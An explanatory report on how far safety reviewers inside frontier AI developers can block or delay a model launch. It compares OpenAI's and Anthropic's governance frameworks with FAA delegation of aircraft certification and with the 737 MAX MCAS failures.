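# Can Safety Officers Employed by an AI Developer Block a Profitable Model Launch?

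## What blocking a launch means, and when a block is credible

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, employ people to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. Many also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. The frameworks differ a good deal on whether the reviewers can hold back a product that the rest of the company wants to sell.

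A reviewer has a release veto if they can stop or delay a model launch and the people who want the launch cannot overrule them on their own. A reviewer whose objection the chief executive can dismiss may have a lot of influence, but has no veto. A stop is a reviewer's decision that delays, narrows or cancels a launch. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that, according to its stock-market filing, Anthropic may delay a release, restrict who gets access, or withhold a model from general use. An override is a senior person's decision to launch despite the reviewer's objection.

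### From training to release

A developer first pre-trains a model on a large body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars, according to the Anthropic prospectus summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The developer then trains the model further. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and improves based on its scores. Finally, the developer tests the model, adds safeguards and puts it on sale.

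Safety concerns can slow the work at any of these stages. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic held up the pre-training of a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft. But most formal review happens between the end of training and the launch, when the company has already paid for training and may have promised customers a release date.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out that review step by step. It covers capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research. It addresses harms that would leave at least thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or cause at least hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

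Staff first run automated tests of the model's capabilities. Scores set in advance suggest when the model may have crossed a danger threshold. Staff test a version that almost never refuses requests, because an attacker would try to get around refusals anyway, and they treat the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI employees, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by outside experts.

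A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), because of the model's cybersecurity capability.

The safeguard review assesses whether the protections are good enough for the capability found in testing. Staff write down the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The SAG may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release. Under the framework, its demands should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

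Sign-off is the last step, and at OpenAI the chief executive or someone they designate gives it. These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Three arrangements

An advisory review ends in a recommendation, which an executive may accept or reject. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a clear example. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without waiting for the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group's advice still has some force, because the company documents its reasoning and employees can ask for a summary. If the chief executive rejects the advice, colleagues may learn that the group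 disagreed and why.

Under a required sign-off, a launch cannot go ahead until a particular employee approves it. The best-documented example is aircraft manufacturing, where some of a manufacturer's own employees approve its designs on the regulator's behalf. Among AI developers, Anthropic comes close to this arrangement. Its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the executive responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's frontier safety framework. According to Sharma, the chief executive and the RSO together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment, and the release plan based on it, are adequate. The RSO therefore has a veto only if the launch cannot go ahead when the two disagree. Even then, if the chief executive can replace the RSO, the veto may last only until the chief executive appoints someone more willing to approve the launch.

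The remaining arrangement gives the power to a board committee. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safeguards and halt a release. Directors don't draw a salary from the manager whose launch they are judging, and a board can usually dismiss a chief executive, which no safety officer can do. But directors depend largely on management for information, and they may hear of a problem only after the people below them have settled it.

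A board's independence also depends on who elects it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration for a public share offering, a trust generally elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on the other seats. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake.

Companies mix these arrangements. OpenAI has an advisory group below the chief executive and a committee above that position. Anthropic normally leaves the decision to two executives, but the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the risk unavoidable.

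### Two conditions

A block is credible only if the safety officer has the formal authority to stop a launch and is willing to use it, and the company is unwilling to override the decision.

An officer's willingness to block a launch depends on what they stand to lose. Refusing may lose them their job, unvested shares, the goodwill of colleagues and perhaps the next job as well, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. The personal risk therefore has to be one an ordinary person could bear, whether through a fixed term, a boss outside the product side of the company, or legal protection against retaliation. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has an anonymous reporting channel. An engineer who spots a violation can use it, but it doesn't protect an officer whose sign-off the launch requires, because colleagues would know who had refused.

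The company's side comes down to a comparison. Call the gain from launching on time D. Call the chance that an override comes to light q, and the penalty that follows P. A company that cares only about the outcome for itself will respect the block when

D < q × P

and will override it when D is larger.

The two conditions depend on each other. An officer who expects to be overridden would suffer all the personal consequences of refusing and achieve nothing, so approving the launch, maybe with a memo listing concerns, starts to look sensible. A company with officers like that rarely has to override anyone.

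D can include more than money. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The argument may well be right, but an executive who accepts it will count the safety benefit of staying at the frontier as part of D, and a refusal will then hold only if the executive faces a larger expected penalty.

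### A worked example

This example is illustrative and doesn't describe an actual dispute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day over 92 days. If a new model affects a fifth of that revenue, or $37 million a day, a week's delay defers about $259 million, which we can use as D.

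The maximum fines in two laws, as enacted, can serve as values for P. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act allows up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows up to 3% of a model provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the two laws.

Even if exposure were certain, a single $1 million fine would be less than half of one percent of D. The company would have to pay the maximum fine for 259 separate violations before the total matched a week of deferred sales.

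The percentage fine could cost more than the delay, depending on which year's turnover counts. The EU act uses the preceding financial year, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $33 billion.

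| Maximum fine | Amount (P) | Chance of exposure (q) needed to match $259 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, one violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| 3% of four quarters like the third quarter of 2025 | $168 million | Impossible |
| 3% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 | About $1 billion | About 26% |
| 3% of four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 | About $2 billion | About 13% |

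So a percentage fine can deter a company from overriding a one-week delay if regulators base it on recent revenue, set it close to the maximum, and have perhaps a one-in-four chance of detecting the violation. For a company growing this fast, a fine based on the previous year's revenue could be too small even if the company were certain to be caught.

The length of the delay matters just as much, because D grows each day while the maximum fine stays fixed. Sharma proposes that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day pause before approving a launch. On the assumptions above, 90 days would defer about $3.3 billion, more than any fine in the table. A threat that secures an extra week of testing may therefore fail to secure three months. Anthropic could still afford to wait, since Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end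 of September.

Deferred revenue is a rough measure of D and may be too high or too low. Some customers will buy a week later, which could make the loss far less than $259 million, but others will switch to a competitor and stay there. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links this partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. If that is right, falling behind can cost much more than the sales lost during the delay.

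P is also wider than a fine. It takes in lost reputation, lawsuits and the departure of staff, each with its own chance of happening, so the full condition is

D < q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + q₃P₃ + …

Reputation depends heavily on what the company has promised. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. Williams and Freund argue that this promise raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that admitting to high risk in a published report will not provoke the same reaction. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, but dropping the promise still made P smaller.

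Lawsuits matter more once a company has public shareholders, as Anthropic has had since November 2026, but they may be less of a threat than they appear. To enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust, outside investors must together hold at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. Sharma adds that other shareholder remedies remain.

Staff departures are the hardest item to estimate and may be the most effective. Colleagues will often know about an override long before any regulator does, so q for this item is close to one. They can also leave without having to prove anything in court.

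A fine, by contrast, requires a breach of the law, and overriding safety advice may not be one. OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive the final decision, so a chief executive who rejects the SAG's advice has followed the published procedure. Any legal penalty would have to rest on something else, such as releasing a model without the safeguards the framework requires.

### Five questions

Outsiders cannot observe D, q or P directly, but the facts that affect them are easier to find. The same five questions apply to an aircraft manufacturer and an AI developer.

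1. Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the reviewer? This largely fixes the personal cost of a refusal. A SAG member who disappoints OpenAI's leadership needs that same leadership for another term.
2. To whom does the reviewer report? A reviewer who answers to the head of the product has to carry an objection through the person with most to lose from it.
3. Who can override the reviewer, and does the company record it? A written record, with a name and reasons entered before the launch, raises q. Without one, an override can later pass for an ordinary difference of opinion.
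4. What does an override cost? The answer covers fines, lawsuits, resignations and broken public promises, set against the value of the days gained.
5. How often has the reviewer used the power, and against what? A stop that held up a major product for a month is better evidence than a dozen small changes to products that nobody was in a hurry to sell.

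## How aviation lets a manufacturer's employees approve its aircraft

Before a US manufacturer can build a new airliner for sale, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design meets its safety, noise and emission standards. The manufacturer's employees do most of the checking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Aircraft Certification* (2022) that the FAA typically hands 90% or more of the compliance decisions on an airliner to the company that designed it. This is called delegation, which means that a regulator grants some of its approval powers to a company or person outside government.

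The FAA delegates partly because the engineers who developed a system usually know it best, and partly because the agency lacks the staff to do all the work itself. According to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the present scheme, certification work grew fivefold in the 50 years to 1993. Delegation also saves time, because a manufacturer with its own approvers has more control over its schedule than one waiting for FAA engineers.

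In *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019), the FAA's employee unions rejected the staffing argument, calling management's statements about a lack of resources inaccurate. They also warned about the safety effects of taking FAA engineers off the critical path of certification. The unions had jobs to protect, but their members also knew the work first-hand.

### From appointed engineers to company units

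The federal government has used private individuals to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor set up programmes to appoint individual engineers as its representatives. In the 1950s it began delegating to whole companies, at first for small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Separate schemes for repairs and alterations followed. In 2005 the FAA merged the company schemes into one, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company grants certain safety approvals on the FAA's behalf. In July 2025 there were 74 active ODA holders and one suspended holder, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar Presentation* (2025).

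A company with an ODA sets up a unit of at least two people to make the approvals. They are company employees, but while they do FAA work, the law treats them as representatives of the FAA Administrator and as independent of their employer.

The 2005 scheme let manufacturers choose the approvers. The FAA had previously appointed individual engineers for limited periods and decided whether to renew them, but it does not regard unit members as its appointees and does not renew their appointments. Boeing and other manufacturers also wanted the FAA to stop reviewing individual members. The FAA replied that it would keep checking a company's choices until the company had shown that it could choose well, and that experienced companies might eventually select members without a review. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, which Congress later enacted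 as part of the reforms that followed the 737 MAX crashes, requires FAA approval of members whom aircraft designers have selected since January 2022.

Supervision moved to the company as well. The company now reviews each member's work, while FAA staff mostly check whether the company has sound procedures. One objector in 2005 warned that the FAA would lose track of technical details and that safety would eventually suffer. The FAA expected the opposite, because its staff could spend more time on the most critical items. It has kept that view, and a 2017 guide by the FAA and industry described a transition to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA". In its latest ODA order, quoted in NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), the FAA still prefers organisations to individual appointees because organisations are more efficient to manage.

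The ODA is more efficient, but it weakens the approvers' ability to refuse. Manufacturers had always paid the approvers on their staff, and under the ODA they also largely decide who remains an approver.

### One design item, from plan to certificate

US standards require an airliner to be able to keep flying safely and land after its tail hits an 8-pound bird at specified speeds. A manufacturer would get approval for this one item through the procedure that GAO describes.

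The manufacturer starts with a certification plan, which lists the standards that apply to the aircraft and explains how the company will show that the design meets each one, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The FAA has to agree to the standards and the methods. For the tail, the manufacturer and the FAA would agree in advance on what evidence would show that it can survive a bird strike.

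The FAA then decides whether to retain the item and have its own staff judge compliance, or to delegate it to a unit member. The manufacturer's design engineers analyse the risk of every system and classify each as higher or lower risk. FAA staff read brief descriptions of the lower-risk systems and can ask for more information or move a system into the higher category. They may retain an item because the technology is new, a failure would endanger the aircraft, or no unit member has the right expertise. They also consider how many FAA staff are available, and sometimes delegate high-risk items.

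The FAA therefore relies on the company's account of its design to decide what to check. That reliance made it especially serious when Boeing employees, as the Justice Department later alleged, lied to the agency about a flight control system on the 737 MAX.

Suppose the FAA delegates to the unit the decision on whether an aircraft's tail complies with the standard. Design engineers carry out the agreed tests and calculations. A unit member compares the results with the standard, raises any problems and, once the engineers have resolved them, signs a finding that the design complies. No other unit member or FAA employee reviews that finding.

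If a unit member won't sign, the FAA lacks some of the evidence it needs. The company could redesign the tail, run more tests or ask the FAA to judge the item itself. It may also be able to have someone else sign. As of a 2022 GAO report, FAA policy let a company substitute a similarly qualified unit member without telling the agency, if the company's procedures manual permitted it. One engineer's refusal could therefore hold up an item only if colleagues would also refuse, or if the engineer took the matter to the FAA.

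When all the findings are complete, the company sends the FAA a final package. FAA staff check that nothing is missing and look at the high-risk findings, often asking about test methods and data. They do not usually have an uninvolved engineer rework the technical case. For an airliner, a board of technical staff also confirms that the company has followed the plan, but doesn't review the findings themselves. The FAA then issues a type certificate, its approval of the design.

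The agency also audits the unit. For years it used an annual checklist and a full audit every two years. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), the order now in force, replaced both with checks spread through the year. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that FAA staff choose these checks based on risk factors, including how many problems the company has yet to correct, and plan them over one to four years.

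### The certificate for each aircraft

A type certificate covers a design, and a manufacturer may build thousands of aircraft to that design. Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA can delegate this step too, and can withdraw that delegation separately.

In July 2026 the FAA said that Boeing could issue airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). That decision did not approve any new design. The largest version of the MAX, the 737-10, did not get its design approval until October (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

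A decision to release an AI model is closer to approving an aircraft's design than to inspecting each aircraft built. Every copy of a model is the same, so there is little to inspect copy by copy, and a mistake in the release decision affects every user.

### What the company owes its approvers

Part 183, Subpart D of the federal aviation regulations, eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), sets out the manufacturer's duties. The three that matter most here are in Section 183.57. The company must give unit members enough authority to do their work, make sure their other duties do not conflict with it, and prevent any other interference that affects how they do it.

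When the FAA proposed that last duty, Raytheon Aircraft and a trade association preferred the wording of an earlier order, which told companies to keep approvers free of "restraints". The FAA kept its own version because the new wording also prohibited interference by the company itself.

Other sections require the company to have an FAA-approved manual that describes where the unit sits in the organisation and how the company appoints and audits its members. The company must also keep each member's name, responsibilities, qualifications and sample signature, along with the data behind every design approval. The FAA can inspect all of this at any time and can suspend or end the ODA for any reason. Unit members may not issue an approval until the FAA has made the findings it reserved for itself.

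The ban on conflicting duties is hard to apply because many unit members also work as designers. Boeing told GAO that its unit members report only to managers inside the unit when they act for the FAA. The rest of the time, they have the same managers and deadlines as the other design engineers. A member who delays an approval may return to a team that is late because of it. Subpart D forbids the company to punish the delay in a way that affects approvals, but the company still decides the member's pay and promotion.

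### How closely the FAA was watching

These rules depend on the FAA noticing when a company breaks them. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, provides the best account of FAA oversight before the 737 MAX crashes. One aircraft manufacturer, unnamed in the audit, approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The FAA had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers, including about 80 ODA holders. Only Boeing had a dedicated FAA oversight office, with around 40 staff.

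The auditors examined six companies and the FAA teams responsible for them. In the 2014 fiscal year, 70 of the 159 FAA engineers and inspectors on those teams did not complete the minimum number of inspections. The companies had 411 people doing FAA work at suppliers' sites, 101 of them abroad. The FAA checked 16 of the 411, all in the United States.

One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 approvers at a manufacturer and reviewed the work of nine of them. The auditors' statistician estimated that an adequate sample would be almost 60. Suppose 20 of 400 approvers were signing off bad work. A random sample of nine would miss all 20 about 63% of the time, and a sample of 60 would miss them about 4% of the time.

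The checks that did take place often concerned trivial matters. Roughly half of the 123 findings from audits of five companies were minor, such as paperwork errors. In one case, the FAA and a company took more than a year to deal with informal notes left in a project folder. Meanwhile, internal audits at four companies had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, and the auditors warned that this pressure could lead people to rush safety-critical work. The companies sent such audits to the FAA, but its offices differed in how and to what extent they reviewed them.

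This evidence comes from six companies in one period. The FAA has since rebuilt its oversight, but the problems persist. The agency's scorecard for 2024 showed lower performance by ODA holders and more violations of airworthiness requirements, although a new rating scale may explain part of the fall in scores.

### Europe's second signature

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further than the FAA in one respect, by having European manufacturers make all the compliance findings on their own aircraft. To make these findings, a manufacturer needs a design organisation approval, which covers everyone who contributes to the design as well as the people who check it.

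European law requires an "independent checking function" inside that organisation. The engineer who designed a part signs a statement that it complies, and a compliance verification engineer then examines the technical case and signs or rejects it. At Airbus, the verification engineers do no design work, though they advise the designers.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs a finding the company makes | The unit member | The design engineer, then a verification engineer |
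| Can engineers approve their own designs? | Yes, though Boeing said its unit members don't | No |
| Regulator's final review | Completeness and high-risk findings, usually without reworking the technical case | The technical case for a sample of high-risk findings |
| Scope of the regulator's audits | The approval work | The approval work and the design work |
| If the company loses its approval | It can continue, with FAA staff and FAA-appointed engineers making the findings | It cannot continue design work or certification |

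The second signature makes an override harder, since a manager must persuade two people, one of whom had no part in the design. But both still work for the manufacturer. The wider audits may matter more, because EASA can examine how the company reached a design decision, whereas the FAA depends largely on the company to disclose what is relevant.

Losing its approval would also hurt a European manufacturer far more than losing an ODA would hurt an American one, so the approval is hard to withdraw. EASA told GAO that it would consider doing so only if a company had failed to resolve a problem. The FAA can withdraw an ODA with less disruption to the company's projects, but it then needs enough staff to take over the work. GAO could not tell whether either system produces safer aircraft, and its account of European practice relies on what EASA and Airbus told it.

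### What an AI safety officer lacks

A unit member applies a written public standard. The bird-strike standard specifies an 8-pound bird even if the aircraft is behind schedule, and a manager who thinks 6 pounds would do has to persuade the FAA to change the rule. The FAA issues special conditions for designs too novel for the existing standards. AI developers write their own thresholds and can revise them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its implied promise to pause. Their reviewers also have to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and an executive can more easily disagree with that judgement in good faith.

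The unit member's power comes from the government. The company can press a unit member to sign, but its chief executive has no authority to sign in the member's place, and the FAA should not certify the design without the required findings. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, has only the role the company gives it.

Unit members are least protected against dismissal. Under the eCFR text, a company does not need the FAA's consent before removing an individual member, but it must keep its list of members open to inspection. If a change of personnel may affect the unit's ability to do a task, the unit must stop that task until the FAA has approved the change. The FAA can therefore see that an approver has gone, though perhaps only afterwards and without learning why. OpenAI's framework gives no regulator a say in who stays on its advisory group.

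## The 737 MAX: why company approvers did not stop a faulty flight control system

Boeing's 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing's unit members, whom the company then called authorized representatives, could have refused to sign. Several knew about at least one of the weaknesses that contributed to the crashes, but congressional investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

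The fullest account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that covered about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. It draws heavily on the October 2019 report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that examined the certification at the FAA's request.

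### What MCAS did

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing one. Because the old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. When the nose was already high, engine thrust pushed it higher still, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one turn required for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken, where FAA rules call for smooth resistance.

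Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so it used software, MCAS, instead. MCAS read the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from a sensor on the side of the fuselage. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots, most of whom didn't know MCAS existed.

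In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speeds and in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing did not analyse what would happen if part of the more powerful system failed.

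The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it. Boeing had already built a more cautious version for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors feeding MCAS | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements of the stabiliser | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees at a time |
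| How pilots stop it | Pull back on the stick | Follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

The day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings on the next flight. The crew landed safely because a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. On 29 October 2018, the next crew fought more than 20 MCAS activations before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within about six minutes, killing 157 people.

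### What the unit members knew

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a flight simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six versions of an internal requirements document between 2015 and 2018. At least four unit members knew about it, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing the documents with the FAA and that no rule had required it to.

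In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They warned in their minutes that emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company, and to tell outsiders that it was an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser. They put the plan to a unit member, who agreed.

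Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before switching from the older 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million with this one customer.

Boeing disputes the committee's account of the 2013 meeting. In a September 2020 letter, a Boeing lawyer wrote that employees had told the FAA about MCAS by name over many years and had described it as "new". The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the system and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim, but it objects that Boeing's description drew attention away from a function no commercial aircraft had previously had. The minutes support the committee on Boeing's motive, because the reason they record for the description is that it would save work.

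In December 2015, a unit member also asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor.

In June 2016, a unit member raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data after a test flight on which MCAS kept countering the pilot's stabiliser adjustments. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty. That was wrong, and MCAS did not shut down on either flight that crashed. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague said he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser far out of position. Boeing reviewed the matter, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The unit member did not take the concerns to the FAA.

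The last episode came after certification, in August 2017, when Boeing told its software supplier that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. A unit member agreed to a plan to delay the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert. Boeing publicly blamed the supplier, although it had tested and approved the software itself in 2015. The FAA's acting head later said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work because it was part of the approved design.

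### Who approved the MCAS documents

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certifying the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). These figures come from the inspector general's 2020 timeline of the certification, which the House committee cites. The Joint Authorities panel put the initial share at about 40%. It also observed that the FAA did not commonly let other companies accept their own certification plans.

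Which approvals the FAA delegated matters more than the total. Boeing submitted the technical case for MCAS under two certification plans, and the FAA originally intended to approve the main safety analysis in each plan itself. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's analysis of the stabiliser system and delegated the approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it rejected the analysis of the flight control computer because some information needed correcting, and in the same response it delegated approval of the corrected version to the unit. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March.

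In the last months before certification, Boeing's unit members had the power to refuse the documents that covered MCAS, but those documents were poor. The Joint Authorities panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans, or some of the papers submitted under them, to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. In a draft review of the certification after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff concluded that an independent reviewer could not have learned from the safety assessment alone how the whole system worked.

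### Pressure from the company

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. The unit's roughly 1,500 members worked on several aircraft programmes, so the percentages are not specific to the people who handled MCAS. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey, but both denied that undue pressure was a significant issue.

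Other evidence makes their answer hard to accept. The Joint Authorities panel also reported signs of undue pressure on unit members and suggested conflicting priorities as a possible cause. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" but acknowledged that it was also there to remind staff of the schedule.

Still, pressure does not explain the individual episodes very well. Unit members put awkward questions in writing in 2015 and 2016, and the committee describes colleagues reassuring them, not managers threatening them. Pressure would also have to explain why all four people known to have seen the simulator result stayed silent. Most survey respondents did not report pressure, and if the four were drawn at random from the respondents, the chance that all of them felt pressured would be about 2%. The true chance could be much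 higher, because people on the same programme share managers and deadlines, but the survey gives little reason to think that pressure explains the silence of all four.

Unit members more plausibly faced a milder form of pressure. Under Boeing's procedures, managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's technical staff. Members could contact the agency directly to clarify a method of showing compliance, but the Joint Authorities panel thought the arrangement prevented the "free communication of issues/concerns". A member who still had doubts after a colleague's plausible answer would have had to go around these managers and advisers to pursue them, on a programme working to a deadline.

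### A system described as a minor change

Boeing's description of MCAS affected what the FAA approved. On the morning of 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing that the redesign had made MCAS much more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the change.

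The Joint Authorities panel concluded that FAA technical staff would not have learned from Boeing's certification papers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, described the company's approach to certification as "slice and dice" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). The inspector general's auditors put more of the blame on the FAA, finding that limitations in its guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's summary, *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

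Boeing replied that it had told the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS could now operate at low speed, and that FAA staff had seen it do so in flight tests. This is partly right. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the redesign because it affected tests they took part in, but they didn't tell other FAA offices. The office that oversaw Boeing and the group that set pilot training learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

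The unit members had better information than the FAA. Between them they knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, the possible weakness of a single sensor and the repeated activations, but no one was responsible for putting these facts together. Teal, who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known any of the three at the time and had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

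### Shared assumptions about pilots

Boeing's engineers saw the simulator result, which looks damning in hindsight, alongside the typical pilot reaction time of about four seconds. The requirements document recorded that figure and also stated that a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. Anyone who expected airline pilots to react in the typical time could treat the slow case as an outlier. They could then regard a false activation as a nuisance that a trained crew would quickly correct, and conclude that there was little to report.

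The replies in June 2016 rest on the same assumption. The engineer who didn't consider repeated activation a safety issue had correctly described how it could go wrong, but he apparently expected pilots to deal with it before the stabiliser moved too far. The colleagues who discounted the unit member's concerns included Boeing's test pilots, who, unlike airline pilots, knew what MCAS was and how it behaved. Indonesian investigators later noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly.

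Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, defended the omission from the manuals at a hearing in October 2019. He said Boeing aimed to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, without teaching them the details of each system. At the same hearing, another Boeing executive conceded that pilots wanted more information and said the company would add it.

Of the four explanations, this one best accounts for the unit members' behaviour. They raised problems but stopped when colleagues told them that pilots or the software would handle them. It also shows the limits of using a company's own engineers as approvers. The unit members knew the design well, but they learned what to expect of pilots from the people whose work they were judging.

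Boeing still had an interest in these assumptions after the crashes. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that when the FAA tested the corrected aircraft, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### Too much delegation for the FAA to notice

The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, to oversee about 1,500 unit members, according to the Joint Authorities panel. It had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The Senate Commerce Committee reports that the inspector general's 2021 audit found similar staffing. An office of that size could not have rechecked 79 certification plans.

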